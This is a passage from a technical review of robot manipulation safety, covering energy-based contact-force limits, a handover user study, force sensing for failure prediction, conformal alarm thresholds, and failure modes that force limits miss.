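The last row uses the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to hands and fingers. A free hand recoils, which reduces the force. With the specification's effective hand mass of 0.6 kg, the peak would be about 133 N. That is below the limit for a brief impact, but far above the 50 N that Mulkana and colleagues claim to guarantee. The calculation shows that the guarantee needs a limit on stiffness. It doesn't predict what a participant would feel, because a real palm with a small object on it may be softer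 than this model.

The formula also assumes that the motors stop pushing at first contact. If they keep pushing with 20 N, the peak force at a stiffness of 4,167 N/m rises from 50 to 74 N. A gripper that slowly presses a hand against a table can apply any force its motors can produce. Once it stops moving, its kinetic energy is zero, so the barrier's safety margin is at its maximum.

The 0.93 kg figure may also be too low, because part of the arm moves with the gripper. If the moving mass were 3 kg, the energy at 0.80 m/s would be 0.97 J, more than three times the limit.

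On hardware, the forces were much lower than these worst cases. Twelve participants handed over five objects in two positions, three times each, for 360 trials. The measured force always stayed below 10 N, and it was below 7 N in 95% of trials. This is good evidence that the complete system was gentle under these conditions, but it doesn't test the energy limit. If the stiffness were 10,000 N/m, an impact with a peak of 10 N would have an energy of only 0.005 J, a sixtieth of what the barrier permits. The policy probably approached the hand slowly enough that the barrier had little effect at contact.

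Mulkana and colleagues had also told the participants to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot. The results differed noticeably between people, so the 360 trials aren't independent. If each person is treated as one independent sample, zero violations among twelve people gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 22% on the share of people who would have a violation in a similar set of trials. Adding participants would tighten this bound much more than running extra trials with the same twelve.

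An engineer who knows an upper limit on stiffness can still use the energy method. If the force on the mug must not exceed 20 N and the stiffness is at most 10,000 N/m, the energy must stay below 0.02 J. A 0.93 kg gripper would therefore have to touch the mug at no more than 0.21 m/s. A separate limit on motor force would have to keep the gripper from pressing too hard afterwards.

### Force sensing in failure prediction

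Many policies now receive force or touch signals as input, but *Wrench-ACT* (2026) points out that most still output only motion commands, so the contact forces are "emergent rather than planned". A monitor that checks an action chunk before execution therefore has the planned positions but no planned force. If the chunk moves the fingertip 2 mm into the mug, the monitor must be programmed or trained to predict that this will produce a force of 20 N.

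Force measurements help with the task itself. In *FTACT* (2025), a robot pressed a bottle against a table, reoriented it and placed it. It succeeded more often when its policy had force and torque input, mainly in the pressing and placing stages. The measurements changed sharply when the bottle touched the table, while camera images didn't reliably show the contact. Each setting had only five trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the experiment didn't test a failure predictor.

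Adding a force sensor may not improve a predictor, because the signal provides little information about contact while the robot moves freely. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) therefore suppresses force and torque signals during free motion and uses them only during contact.

*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) covers plug insertion, screwing and polishing. Its dataset includes failures that change the force only slightly, and controllers that vary the robot's path and timing. The paper cites earlier evidence that anomaly detection is less accurate during contact. This makes sense because normal contact produces large, variable forces, so a small deviation is harder to recognise than an unexpected force in free space.

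A detector that responds only after an unusual force occurs may also be too late to protect the mug, as the 20 ms calculation shows. *MAIA* (2026) tries to predict such anomalies by using images, planned actions and force-torque measurements to model how the contact will develop. It notes that earlier monitors, including those that predict the results of planned actions, seldom model physical interaction explicitly. Kim and colleagues' bottle experiment supports the use of touch in such predictions.

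Conformal prediction could turn a force prediction into an alarm with a known upper bound on its miss rate. Suppose an engineer records 19 runs with finger sensors and compares each run's highest measured force with its highest predicted force. In the run with the largest underprediction, the prediction was 6 N too low. If a new run is exchangeable with these 19, there is at most a 5% chance that its peak force will exceed the predicted peak by more than 6 N. With an alarm set at a predicted 14 N, there is therefore at most a 5% chance that the new run will exceed the 20 N limit without triggering the alarm.

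This calculation doesn't require a stiffness value, but a margin measured on paper cups wouldn't apply to ceramic mugs. The engineer also has to measure the force on both successful and failed runs, but Zhang and colleagues report that data on contact failures and near misses are scarce.

### Failures that the specification leaves out

A limit on peak force doesn't prevent all contact damage. A force of 10 N produces a pressure of 10 kPa when spread over 10 cm² of skin, but 10 MPa when concentrated on the 1 mm² tip of a screw. Mulkana and colleagues say that comfort also depends on the impulse, duration and area of contact, but leave these factors for future work. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the force's size, its rate of increase and its total over time.

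Some damage builds up over many runs. Suppose each grasp at 15 N uses up 0.5% of the life of a mug's handle. Every run stays below 20 N, but the handle breaks after 200 grasps. A barrier could include the accumulated damage as another state variable, but the engineer would need a formula for how each grasp adds to it. The statistical methods assume that runs are exchangeable, which is no longer true if the robot keeps using the same mug, because later runs are more likely to fail than earlier ones. Using a new mug for every calibration run would restore exchangeability among those runs but would hide the wear.

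Heat can also build up while the robot stands still. A barrier on position stays satisfied while a gripper holds a plastic cup still above a hotplate, even as the cup heats up. Adding temperature to the state would solve this if a sensor measured it or a model predicted it accurately enough, but the wax experiment showed that an ordinary camera may not provide that information.

Even filters trained to prevent spills, such as the latent safety filters for bags of sweets, cover only the kinds of spill that people labelled. If people labelled only sweets on the table, the filters may miss a few on the floor.

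A robot can also do the wrong task safely. If the instruction is to bring the blue mug and the policy brings the red one without hitting anything or exceeding a force limit, neither a collision barrier nor a force barrier would intervene. A PAC bound or conformal alarm can count this as a failure if the person labelling the runs compares the result with the instruction. For an instruction such as "clear the table", two people may disagree about whether the robot should have thrown away a half-finished drink, and the error rate then depends on whose label the engineer uses.

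People could use language to state limits that engineers forgot, such as a maximum of 5 N on a cable or a ban on pressing a painted surface. A program has to translate these words into a force and a region before a barrier can enforce them. Zhang and colleagues warn that current foundation models make mistakes in this translation. If the model picks the wrong side of the object, the gripper can scratch the paint even though the barrier works exactly as proved.
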